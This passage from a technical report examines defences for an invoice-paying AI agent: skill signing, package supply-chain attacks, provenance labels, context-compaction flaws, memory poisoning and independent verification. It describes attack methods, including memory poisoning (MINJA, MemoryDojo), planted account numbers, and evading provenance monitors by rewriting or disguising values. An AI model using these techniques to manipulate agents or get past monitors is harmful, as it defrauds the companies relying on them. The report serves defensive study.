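4. Check that the signer may sign skills with this secrecy label.
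5. Check that the person running the agent has clearance for it.
6. Check that the signer has the authority to attest the claimed verification level. A skill that claims no level counts as unverified.
7. Register the declared capabilities and the level with the gate, the part of the runtime that checks tool calls.

A failure at any step stops the skill from loading and leaves a record in the log. After startup, nobody can add a skill without restarting the runtime. The agent can't edit a loaded skill unless the operator approves the edit, and the edited version must go through verification again before the next session.

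The gate treats an action as reversible if the runtime can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. The runtime can hold a file change in memory and discard it later, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Reversible actions go ahead at every level. Whether an irreversible action needs approval first depends on the level.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need a fresh decision |
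|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them, whether or not the manifest declares them |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | Those the manifest doesn't declare |
| Tested | The skill has also passed an adversarial test | The same, but the runtime also compares its log with the actual effects during the session and stops if they differ |
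| Formal | A tool has produced a proof that a machine can check | The same as for a tested skill |

Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. An operator can leave the fresh decision to a person, a written policy or a remote service, or have the runtime refuse every request.

The paper contradicts itself about undeclared actions. In its description of manifests, the gate denies them outright, but in its rules for the levels, the gate passes them on for a decision. Under those rules, a hurried employee might approve an unexpected request from the invoice skill to contact an unknown server.

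The declared level also restores some of the trust in signers that Metere set out to remove. Its evidence is one signer's professional judgement, and once that is given, the runtime no longer requests approval for any declared action. A careless reviewer, or someone who stole that reviewer's key, could therefore switch off most approvals. Metere assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's signing key or altered the runtime.

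### Comparing approved actions with their effects

To reach the tested level, a skill must pass a comparison between what the runtime approved and what actually changed. The tester chooses a set of objects the agent can alter, such as files or records, and captures their state before and after a run. *D* is the collection of changes between the two states. *S* is the collection of irreversible actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. The function *π* reduces each entry to its operation and target, for example "delete" and a file name. The run passes if

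*π(D) = π(S)*

with repeated entries counted separately. The comparison fails if something changed without approval, or if the log contains an action that never took place. It also fails if an approved action silently had no effect, or hit a different target from the one approved.

Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 runs on simulated collections of 10 to 200 files, with two to eight agents in roles such as "cleaner", which proposes deleting old files. Some runs were clean, and in the others Metere planted one of the four faults. The comparison raised no false alarms and missed no planted fault. The planted faults were exactly the mismatches it looks for, so this mainly confirms that the program compares the two collections correctly. The gate in these runs approved every irreversible action, and a harmful deletion passed as long as the log recorded it.

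In another test, ten families of language models wrote 9,724 requests, about half of them attacks, for agents connected to the messaging services Discord and Telegram. The runtime, which combined the comparison with a scanner for leaked data, caught 76.3% of the attacks and blocked no legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to write an attack or wrote it incorrectly, and reports that the runtime caught every request that contained a real fault. Metere works at Enclawed, which has the same name as the runtime, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

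The paper lists several failures that the comparison cannot detect. The comparison ignores content and amounts, so it would pass a transfer of 4,820 euros when the approval was to pay the same supplier 4,280 euros. It also passes harmful text written to an approved file. If an outsider changes an object during the run, the comparison may attribute that change to the agent or match it to a legitimate approval for the same target. It also misses a leak if the agent only reads data and sends it through a channel the log doesn't cover, because no object in the set changes.

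The credential theft fits that last description. A PDF skill that stole credentials through its own network connection could pass the comparison and reach the tested level, unless the signer noticed the code when examining it. The manifest would still help if something outside the skill enforced the skill's lack of network access.

### When the publisher's identity is wrong

Most operators rely on the publisher's identity instead of reviewing every package themselves. A flaw in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, showed that a registry can name the wrong person as the publisher.

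npm's Trusted Publishing feature replaces long-lived publishing passwords, which attackers often steal. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file, a script that builds and releases the package, may publish it. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches build provenance automatically.

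The security company Bloom found that npm identified the repository by its name alone. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the token, but npm didn't check that number, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). If the maintainer of the PDF package authorised the repository "acme/pdf-reader" and later renamed the "acme" account, an attacker could register the abandoned name, create a matching repository and workflow file, and publish a new version of the package without stealing anything. The release would carry valid provenance naming the attacker's repository.

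Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Lakshmanan (2026) reports in *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* that the attack worked only if the authorised repository had never published a version of the package, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first release. A maintainer could authorise a repository without ever publishing from it because, according to npm's *Trusted publishers* documentation, the registry still accepted manual releases and older kinds of password after the feature was set up. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. Bloom researcher Golan Myers told Help Net Security that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

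Bloom reported the problem to GitHub, which owns npm, on June 6, 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a release first. Publishing the release ties the authorisation to the permanent number. Bloom says the equivalent feature for GitLab has the same weakness.

Help Net Security advises users to check that a package's provenance names the right repository. This helps if they know the project's current name. If they still have the old name on record and an attacker has since taken it, the attacker's package would pass the check. Comparing GitHub's permanent numeric IDs instead of names avoids this problem.

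### When the identity is right and the code is malicious

Correct identification would not have prevented several other attacks in 2026. On June 1, more than 30 packages from Red Hat's cloud services appeared on npm containing a program that steals credentials. An attacker had used a maintainer's account to add a false release workflow to temporary branches (side copies of the source code). Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's file name and not the branch. The packages carried valid SLSA provenance that correctly recorded the temporary branch, but nobody used this evidence. A rule that accepts releases only from the protected main branch would have refused them.

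The attack on keyv, a library with about 127 million weekly downloads, left no such clue. According to SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind the project on August 4, added malicious code to the main branch and triggered the normal release process. The resulting provenance was valid and accurate. A legitimate release by the same maintainer would have produced the same kind of record, so a rule that checks only provenance cannot distinguish the two, just as the filter cannot distinguish the faulty invoice payments from sound ones.

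The third attack hit a component made for agents, an MCP server called dforge-mcp. On September 9, an attacker with access to its source code released a version that opened a remote connection for the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the release had valid provenance and an entry in Sigstore's public log. The security firm CloudSEK, which investigated, found that the attacker had used stolen access and had not exploited any flaw in GitHub or npm. Because npm trusted the repository's release process, anyone who could change the source could publish.

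PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, gives the same warning about its own version of Trusted Publishing in its *Security model* documentation, where it says a weak release workflow can be as damaging as a stolen password. Trusted Publishing removes one secret that attackers used to steal, but it makes the account that controls the source code more valuable to them. Since June, npm has frozen important accounts for 72 hours after an email change or the use of a recovery code, according to GitHub. That protects npm accounts, but keyv's attacker took over a GitHub account.

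Requiring a second person closes part of this gap. SLSA has added a source track that grades how changes enter a repository. Its highest level requires two trusted people to approve each change, so an attacker would need to control two accounts. npm offers staged publishing, in which a person has to approve a finished release before it becomes public. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) reports that since September, nobody can approve a staged release until a malware scan has finished. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that from January 2027, the older publishing passwords will only work for submitting releases for this approval.

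### Accepting new versions more slowly

An operator can avoid relying on the security of a publisher's account by loading only reviewed versions of a component, identified by hash. If an accounting agent's PDF package is pinned this way, a malicious release published from a stolen account doesn't reach the agent until someone chooses to update. The reviewer might still miss the malicious code, but an attacker can no longer get it into the agent just by stealing the publisher's account.

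Delaying new releases takes less work than reviewing them. The malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, so an operator who held back every release for a day would not have installed it. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub announced a firewall that can impose such a delay before a package reaches a developer or a coding agent. A delay works only if somebody else discovers the malware during it, and it also holds up urgent security fixes. The firewall also blocks known malware, but the public vulnerability databases CloudSEK had checked when it published its report on September 20 had no entry for the dforge-mcp release.

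npm 12, which came out in July 2026, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user allows it. That removes the route the keyv malware used, which stole credentials while the package was still installing. The dforge-mcp code ran when the agent's software started the server, so the new default would not have stopped it.

The work of reviewing packages depends on how many an agent installs. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting those packages' own dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom stopped one customer's agent from installing a package that the npm flaw had exposed. An accounts agent that reads invoices may use the same few packages for months, so its operator can review and pin them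 all. A coding agent that chooses new libraries every day would have to either work from an approved list or install code nobody at the company has examined.

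## The case for tracking where an agent's data came from

Reviewing and pinning every component of the accounts agent would not stop the payment to the false account, because an agent acts on the data it reads, and checks on its code do not cover that data.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer make the general argument in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2025. They define integrity as a guarantee that nobody changes data without authorisation and that people can verify every transformation of it. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor supplied faulty data. They want builders to authenticate data sources, sign sensor readings, compare several input channels, and restrict where information may flow. They argue that people sometimes notice bad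 data, but an autonomous system may miss the warning signs and make the damage worse.

Authenticating a source on arrival is not enough if the agent uses the data much later. The accounts agent might read an account number in an email on Monday, save it in its notes, and use it to pay the invoice on Friday. By then the number is just a string of digits, and the filter cannot detect that it came from an email. Provenance tracking attaches the origin to the value and keeps it there until the agent uses the value, so the filter can check the origin.

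Tracking where data came from could catch some versions of the false account attack. Suppose the attacker emailed a fake notice that the supplier had changed banks, and an agent copied the new account number into the directory. If the directory entry is still labeled "from an email", a rule can block payments to that account.

### Labels and the rules that use them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, describes two basic labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable, and public data may go wherever secret data is allowed, but not the reverse.

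When an agent mixes values, the result takes the more restrictive label on each count. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, write a label as a sensitivity level *s*, a set of categories *C* such as "credential", and a trust flag *t*. Two labels combine as follows:

*(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)*

The result has the higher sensitivity and all the categories of both inputs, and it counts as trusted only if both inputs do. Adding a public sentence to a private report therefore leaves the report private. For the invoice, the trust flags might look like this:

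| Value | Where the agent got it | Trust flag |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The employee's request | Trusted |
| Account number | The account field of the directory | Trusted |
| Account number | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Amount | The PDF | Untrusted |
| Payment reference, made from the supplier's name and the invoice number | The request and the PDF | Untrusted |

The company needs a separate rule for each argument of a payment. It can't require every argument to come from a trusted source, because the amount may appear only in the invoice. The amount can come from the invoice if it is below 10,000 euros, but the account number must come from the directory.

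Agenra can enforce such a rule because the agent never handles the digits directly. The monitor stores each tool result, records which tool produced it, and gives the agent a handle, a short name that stands for the stored value. The example that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use is an agent that emails a report to an address from a company directory. Applied to the invoice, the process would run like this:

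1. Before the task starts, the company installs the rule that the payee's account must be the account field of a successful directory lookup.
2. The agent looks up the supplier. The monitor stores the account number as *h1* and records the lookup as its producer.
3. The agent reads the PDF, which gives a "new" account number. The monitor stores it as *h2* and records the PDF reader as its producer.
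4. The agent asks to pay *h2*. The monitor retrieves the stored value and its producer, finds that the producer is not the directory lookup, and refuses.

The monitor would reject *h2* even if its digits matched those in *h1*, because the rule checks what produced the value, not its content. The agent can't claim that the PDF's number came from the directory, since the monitor keeps the records. NOMOS also takes facts only from trusted fields, but origin rules go further by tying a specific argument to a specific source.

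Such rules are easy to leave incomplete. In the report example, the body of the email had to come from a program that removes private fields. An agent could satisfy that rule by running the program on an attacker's document, until Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule about the program's input. The rule for the accounts agent has a similar gap. If an invoice leads the agent to look up a different supplier, the lookup returns a genuine directory account that belongs to the wrong company. The rule would also have to cover the name the agent looks up, for instance by requiring it to come from the purchase order.

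Data can carry a signed record of its origin before it reaches the agent. C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches such a record to images, videos and documents. The record contains a hash of the content and can list who or what produced it and how it was edited. If a supplier signed its invoices this way, the agent's software could detect an invoice altered in transit. A missing record would reveal little, because many programs strip these records and most suppliers never add them. The signature also doesn't cover a paraphrase, because rewording the document changes the signed content.

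### What a language model does to labels

An ordinary program handles data in explicit steps, so a monitor can follow each value from one step to the next. A language model generates text from everything in its context, and no one can reliably tell which of the words it read influenced which of the words it wrote. The cautious assumption is that every output depends on every input, so one untrusted PDF makes everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. FORGE's stricter policy worked this way and kept the agent from finishing most ordinary tasks.

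The Dual LLM pattern avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names FIDES and CaMeL as systems that use it. The planning model works from the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and returns the amount and account number as stored values that the planner can pass on without reading. This works well for invoices, because the steps for paying one are much the same whatever it contains. It works much less well when the plan depends on the untrusted text, as with the request "do what the supplier's letter asks".

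Other systems let the model read everything and then look for copied text. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for authorisation and data provenance that stores fingerprints of short stretches of text from each source and searches for them in later tool calls. Rewriting the arguments of a call got past the check. The gate also blocked actions in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work often reuses text.

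OpenAgentFlow has a similar weakness. Its monitor records a sensitive value, such as a phone number, when a tool returns it, and then checks later actions by any agent for that value. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor blocked all 158 straightforward leaks between apps or tools in a 300-case test. But its matching rules missed all ten leaks in which the value was disguised, and blocked all ten harmless values that resembled sensitive ones.

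In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues examined what happens when the origin record itself is wrong. The system passed 19 of the 20 cases.

| Fault in the origin record | Cases | Expected verdicts | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 5 | 5 allow | The agent claims that a value came from the contacts list, but the monitor never saw it come from there |
| Stripped | 5 | 4 block, 1 allow | The origin record is gone, though the value may still look sensitive |
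| Excessive | 5 | 2 block, 3 allow | A number such as a room code may match a sensitive value by chance |
| Missing | 5 | 5 allow | A sensitive value in unusual formatting or ordinary words no longer matches the record |

The score does not mean that the system caught 95% of provenance faults. In the last group, the values are sensitive but the expected verdict is still "allow", so a pass there appears to record a known miss. The forgery cases test only false claims that a value came from a sensitive source, which the monitor rightly ignored. The accounts agent's case involves the opposite false claim, that the PDF's account number came from the trusted directory. A monitor that ignores all the agent's claims about origins should resist that too, but these cases don't test it.

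### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary where a filter would look for the user's latest message.

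That placement misleads filters such as Progent, which derive a policy from the user's request. In one test, the user had said which account the rent should go to, and a notice from the attacker gave another account as plain information. After the summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed it. The summarizing models tended to flag planted instructions but seldom flagged planted data.

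Progent's own integrations avoid this failure because they write one policy at the start of a session. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request because an agent finished 68% of later tasks that way, compared with only 12% under a fixed policy.

They also prove that better summaries would not solve the problem. Let *p_L* be the probability that a filter allows the account number in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *p_A* the probability when an attacker wrote it. *P_L* and *P_A* are the distributions of the text the filter reads in each case. For any filter that has only the text,

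*p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)*

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. An attacker who copies the form of a genuine change-of-bank notice well enough brings the distance between genuine and forged notices close to 0. The filter then has to allow both about equally often. Planted instructions are easier to detect because ordinary records rarely contain commands to a model.

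Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the filter different inputs. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged whenever the conversation is summarised. The agent still reads the summary, but the filter receives the complete list of tagged messages in order. If a message is missing or altered, the filter blocks every call. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attacker's action went through, and the defence also withstood eight attacks designed to bypass it.

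This protects an account number that the user has stated. If an employee just tells the agent to "pay the invoice", the agent has to get the number from a document or a database, and the limit still applies unless the filter can authenticate that source.

### Poisoned memory

An attacker who plants a false entry in an agent's long-term memory can influence the agent's decisions long after the email or web page that carried it is no longer in the conversation.

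Researchers first studied attacks of this type on collections of documents, and *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) summarizes the early work. PoisonedRAG plants texts in a knowledge base that a model searches before it answers. The attacker optimizes the texts so that the search finds them and the model gives the wrong answer. The attack achieved about 90% success with five planted texts for each target question. AgentPoison plants examples of past behaviour that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger the attacker chose. It often succeeded even when the planted examples made up a very small part of the memory.

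A MINJA attacker needs no access to the agent's memory. The attacker uses the agent like any other user, asking questions that lead it to generate and store harmful reasoning. The questions include intermediate steps that connect a victim's likely request to the attacker's goal, and the attacker gradually shortens them until the stored record looks ordinary. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers claim that over 95% of attempts to store a record worked and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. The paper objects that they tested largely under idealized conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier attacks for assuming access to the memory store or to the user's login.

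Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in a newer benchmark, *MemoryDojo*, which let the attacker add text to one tool result and nothing else. They then ran the agent, built on GPT-5.6-Luna, through a series of ordinary tasks with five memory systems. Each task started a fresh conversation, so the planted text could affect later tasks only through memory. The table gives results for tasks in a single field, such as banking. For the last column, another model rewrote the planted text over several rounds to suit each memory system.

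| Memory system | Runs in which the system stored the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal | The same, with rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
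| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stores nearly everything but returns short facts about relations between things, which often omit the planted text. Memories that already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation were harder to exploit. In those tests, which mixed several fields, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. None of the tests included a defence.

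MemoryDojo plants instructions, which a detector may recognize. Karunanidhi planted false statements, such as that the user has 15 playlists when the user has 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory, and the share of questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system, Aegis, screens everything before storing it. It caught 83% of planted instructions in another test but none of Karunanidhi's 360 false statements. A screener can't detect that 15 is wrong without the correct number from another source.

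Aegis also labels each memory by the channel it came through and uses the label when it ranks memories for retrieval:

*score = w × similarity to the question + v × trust*

With Aegis's default weights for trust and similarity, a trusted memory ranked above an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's similarity score was less than 0.175 higher. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity by using the same words as the questions, so the ranking had no measurable effect. When Karunanidhi raised the weight on trust, accuracy recovered from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers had also arrived through untrusted channels, the ranking excluded all of them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi works at the company that develops Aegis, and these results do not favour its product.

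An accounts agent is in that second position, since much of what it needs to remember comes from outside, in invoices and suppliers' emails. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the results can be untrusted memories instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this. A company can also check the label when the agent tries to make a payment. The agent can then remember an account number from an email and mention it to an employee, but is not allowed to pay money into that account.

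For this to work, the label has to survive when the agent copies data in memory. When an agent acts on a planted memory, it may store a record of what it did, and the new entry appears to be the agent's own. In the A-MEM runs with rewritten text, such copies were present in 63% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved planted material. Karunanidhi cites a proof by Louck that a defence is unsound if it judges trust only from a memory's content or from how the memory was derived. An attacker can disguise a memory's origin through the agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats the claim, or several planted sources that seem to confirm each other. The system therefore has to record the origin when the data first arrives and keep it unchanged through every copy.

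### When the trusted source is wrong

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. In the invoice example, an attacker might use a stolen password to replace the account number in the supplier directory. The lookup would then return the attacker's number with the right producer and a trusted label, and the payment would go through. An account number mistyped by a clerk would get the same label.

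The rule still makes the attack harder, because sending a convincing email is no longer enough. But how well it works depends on who can change the directory and whether the company keeps a reliable record of changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The survey also found that few systems report protecting their traces against tampering. If attackers can edit the labels, they can make a false account appear to come from a trusted source without changing the directory.

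Untrusted data can also do harm without supplying a forbidden argument or an instruction. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. A paper describes itself as the best work in its field according to leading experts, and the agent gives it a better review. Qu and colleagues define the property that such an attack breaks. Let *q* be the user's question, *d* the document and *J* the agent's decision. If *δ* is added text that doesn't change the correct answer, then the agent should satisfy

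*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

where *d ⊕ δ* is the document with the text added. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but as giving no protection against this kind of manipulation. Their argument rests on examples, so it doesn't establish how often current agents give in.

The accounts agent also makes judgements, such as whether a late-payment fee is justified. The supplier might add a sentence saying that the finance director accepted the fee by phone. The agent could then pay the fee to the correct account, within the limit, without breaking a rule. The company can require a trusted record of the director's approval, so that the agent checks where the approval came from instead of judging the supplier's claim. This check does not work when the task is to assess the untrusted text itself, as in a paper review or a comparison of suppliers'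 offers, because the agent has to read that text to do the job.

### Confirming a value by another route

Supporters of provenance tracking can respond to the problem of a compromised directory by calling for a second source. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend several input channels for this reason. Agenra uses a weaker check. It discards an address if two lookups return different results, but a compromised directory may give the same wrong answer twice. The accounts agent would do better to compare the directory with the signed contract or with the account that received earlier payments. The sources have to be independent. If the company's payment system and its contract database both copy account numbers from the directory, a match between them is no better evidence than the directory alone.

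A freshness limit restricts how old a value may be when the agent uses it. For example, the company could require the agent to look up an account number on the day of the payment instead of taking it from memory, which removes the risk from an old poisoned entry. The company could also hold payments to any account number that has changed in the past month, because a recent change to a supplier's details is a warning sign. A patient attacker can wait out the month, but the delay gives the real supplier time to ask why nobody has paid.

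An employee can confirm the change through a separate channel by phoning the supplier and reading out the new account number. The phone number has to come from the contract or another older record, because an attacker who forged the change-of-bank notice may have put a phone number on it too. These calls bring back some of the work the agent was meant to save. But most suppliers seldom change banks, so the company could require a call only before the first payment to an account and after any change.

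## The case for checking results against independent evidence

The accounts agent could pay 4,820 euros instead of 4,280 even if it ran only reviewed code, took the payee's account number from a reliable directory, and read a genuine invoice. Inspecting the PDF package and tracing the amount's source would both miss the error, because neither compares the amount in the payment call with the amount on the invoice. External verification makes that comparison, using evidence from outside both the agent and the filter's inputs.

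The main argument for checking results against independent evidence is that an agent can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. An agent making a payment may misread a digit, use an old price, confuse two suppliers or receive an altered figure from a tampered package. If the company knows what it owes, a single comparison catches the wrong amount whatever the cause. There is a similar argument for filters, but they miss wrong payments that the policy allows, which the comparison also catches.

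An agent can also reach the right result by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, gives the example of an agent that correctly issues a refund without first establishing the facts that justify it. In controlled tests, agents sometimes found relevant information but acted without the decisive piece. An agent that works this way may later issue a refund that the customer is not owed.

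### From permission to acceptance

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls outcome verification "the missing middle". The evaluations Zhu and Cai reviewed measure whether the model chose a plausible action or whether the final state passed a benchmark's test. They argue that safe delegation also depends on the steps in between. The system has to interpret the request correctly and confirm that the person was authorized to make it. Each action has to be permitted under current conditions and have the expected effect. Somebody then has to observe the result and its important side effects, and contain any failure.

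Wang and colleagues design such a chain for engineering agents, with four stages: admission, execution, observation and acceptance. In their cooling-plate example, the system checks at admission whether the agent may widen the channels. This is the only stage a runtime execution filter covers. At execution, the system records the inputs the design program actually received. At observation, it reopens the saved file and measures the channels, because the agent's report of success doesn't count as evidence. At acceptance, it checks whether the evidence covers every requirement, whether the design meets them, and whether anyone has changed the official design in the meantime.

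In one test case, a simulation with low coolant flow ran properly and produced all the required evidence, but the plate reached 74.85 °C, above the 40 °C limit. The system recorded the evidence as complete and the design as failed. In another, a simulation took about 91 seconds, although its authorisation lasted 60. The system set the result aside and compared it with the current design before accepting it. These cases test how the system handles such results, and the temperatures don't predict how a real plate would perform.

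The agent works on a candidate copy, so a bad change can fail the acceptance checks before it reaches the official design. A company can handle payments the same way by having the agent save each one as a draft and releasing it only after it passes the checks.

### What makes a check independent

A check needs evidence of what happened and a separate account of what should have happened, according to *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots. For a payment, these could be the bank's record and the purchase order. The survey warns that a verifier may depend on the same evidence as the agent it checks.

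The harm this does is easy to calculate:

*P(undetected error) = P(agent is wrong) × P(check passes, given that the agent is wrong)*

Suppose the agent misreads the amount on one invoice in 100. If the check passes one in 100 of the wrong amounts, one invoice in 10,000 has an undetected error. If the check passes every wrong amount, the rate of undetected errors is one in 100, even if the check never rejects a correct amount.

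A check is therefore independent of a particular error if the cause of that error doesn't also make the check pass. This rules out a second program that takes the amount from the same tampered PDF package, a second copy of the agent's model if the invoice's typeface misleads both copies, and a checker that accepts the agent's statement that it has verified the total. Zhu and Cai make the same point about teams of agents. Giving copies of one model different role names doesn't make them independent, and a critic that reads the same misleading material as the agent is not an external verifier.

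Wang and colleagues count a source shared by two results as a common cause only if an error in it could affect the quantity under test and nobody has controlled for that error. Two simulations of the cooling plate can agree on a wrong temperature if both use the same faulty mesh, the grid on which the program calculates. Wang and colleagues want the system to examine the files each simulation actually used, because simulations that engineers planned as separate may load the same stored mesh.

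The main methods are listed below, starting with those that give the most definite answers and ending with those that depend most on judgement.

| Method | What it needs | When it can run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record back | Access to the system that holds the record, and a written condition for success | After the action, or on a draft | Extra queries, and a condition for each kind of action |
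| Recomputing from the source | The original document and a different way of reading it | Before the action | A second extraction |
| Matching other records | Records that someone other than the agent made | Before the action | Keeping the records and resolving mismatches |
| Running tests | A safe copy of the system, and tests the agent didn't write | Before release, then during a gradual release | Writing and maintaining the tests |
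| Checking claims | Reliable sources for each claim | Before the text goes out | A search and a judgement for every claim |
| Asking a person | Someone with first-hand knowledge, and a separate way to reach them | Before the action, if it can wait | Staff time and delay |

### Reading the record back

A bank may carry out a payment although its reply gets lost on the way. An agent that interprets the missing reply as a failure will then pay twice. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a small program around each tool to prevent this:

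1. The program sends the request with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.
2. If the reply is unclear, the program waits and then queries the record itself.
3. If the record shows that the action worked, the program stops. If it shows that the action failed, the program retries with the same key. If the record is inconclusive, the program waits and queries again.

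The test used a simulation whose tools sometimes lost replies, returned old data or completed only part of an action. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicate actions fell from 72% to 20% on a customer-activation task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking, so the benefit for a more careful agent might be smaller. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full program.

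Reading back can also correct what the agent tells its user. One test in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) used tools that completed only part of a job but returned replies that overstated what they had done. Verification raised the share of correct final reports by 52 percentage points across 27 pairs of runs (95% interval: 26 to 78 points). A GPT model in the study gained nothing from verification because it already reported uncertain results cautiously. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a system that enforces such caution by keeping each outcome "pending" until a verifier confirms it, a status the agent's own messages can't change.

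Reading back would not catch the misread invoice. In the invoice task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues count the action as successful if

*the record exists, and its invoice number matches, and stored amount = amount the agent sent*

If the agent sends 4,820 and the system stores 4,820, the condition holds. Reading the stored value back can confirm the write even if the system's reply was lost, but it can't show whether 4,820 was the right amount, because that figure came from the agent.

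### Recomputing from the source

The company can catch the misread amount by having a second program extract the amount from the original PDF. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tests a general checker of this kind for agents that operate desktop software. The checker receives the user's instruction and access to the computer, but not the agent's messages or plan. It has to find the finished work itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

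In one task, the checker found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the user's calendar, although a downloaded file contained all 14. In another, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the source material and found that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The agent corrected it using a newer email.

However, the checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it in a set of 108 tasks. Yang and colleagues judged that 14 of the imperfect results had faults a check of the files' structure could have caught, such as work saved in the wrong place. Most of the others contained wrong values or errors of reasoning. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker was not enough, because the checker read the same sources and interpreted them in the same way. The checker still helped somewhat, as the agent fully completed 26.9% of tasks with it and 23.1% without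 it.

The second program for the invoice should therefore use different extraction software, and preferably a different kind of evidence from the page, such as the sum of the line items. If that sum is 4,280 euros, the agent has misread the total. But if the supplier has charged for goods it never delivered, both programs will read the inflated total correctly.

### Matching the invoice, the order and the delivery

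Accountants guard against wrong invoices with a three-way match. They compare the invoice with the purchase order, which gives the agreed quantity and price, and with the delivery record, which gives the quantity that arrived. Suppose the company ordered 40 cartons of printer paper at 107 euros each, and the warehouse signed for all 40. Leaving tax aside, the rule is

*payment ≤ quantity received × agreed price + tolerance*

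The company owes 40 × 107 = 4,280 euros. With a tolerance of 2%, the limit is 4,365.60 euros, so the rule holds the payment of 4,820. The excess of 540 euros is a multiple of nine, which suggests that two digits were swapped. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and bookkeepers have long used this to recognise transposed figures.

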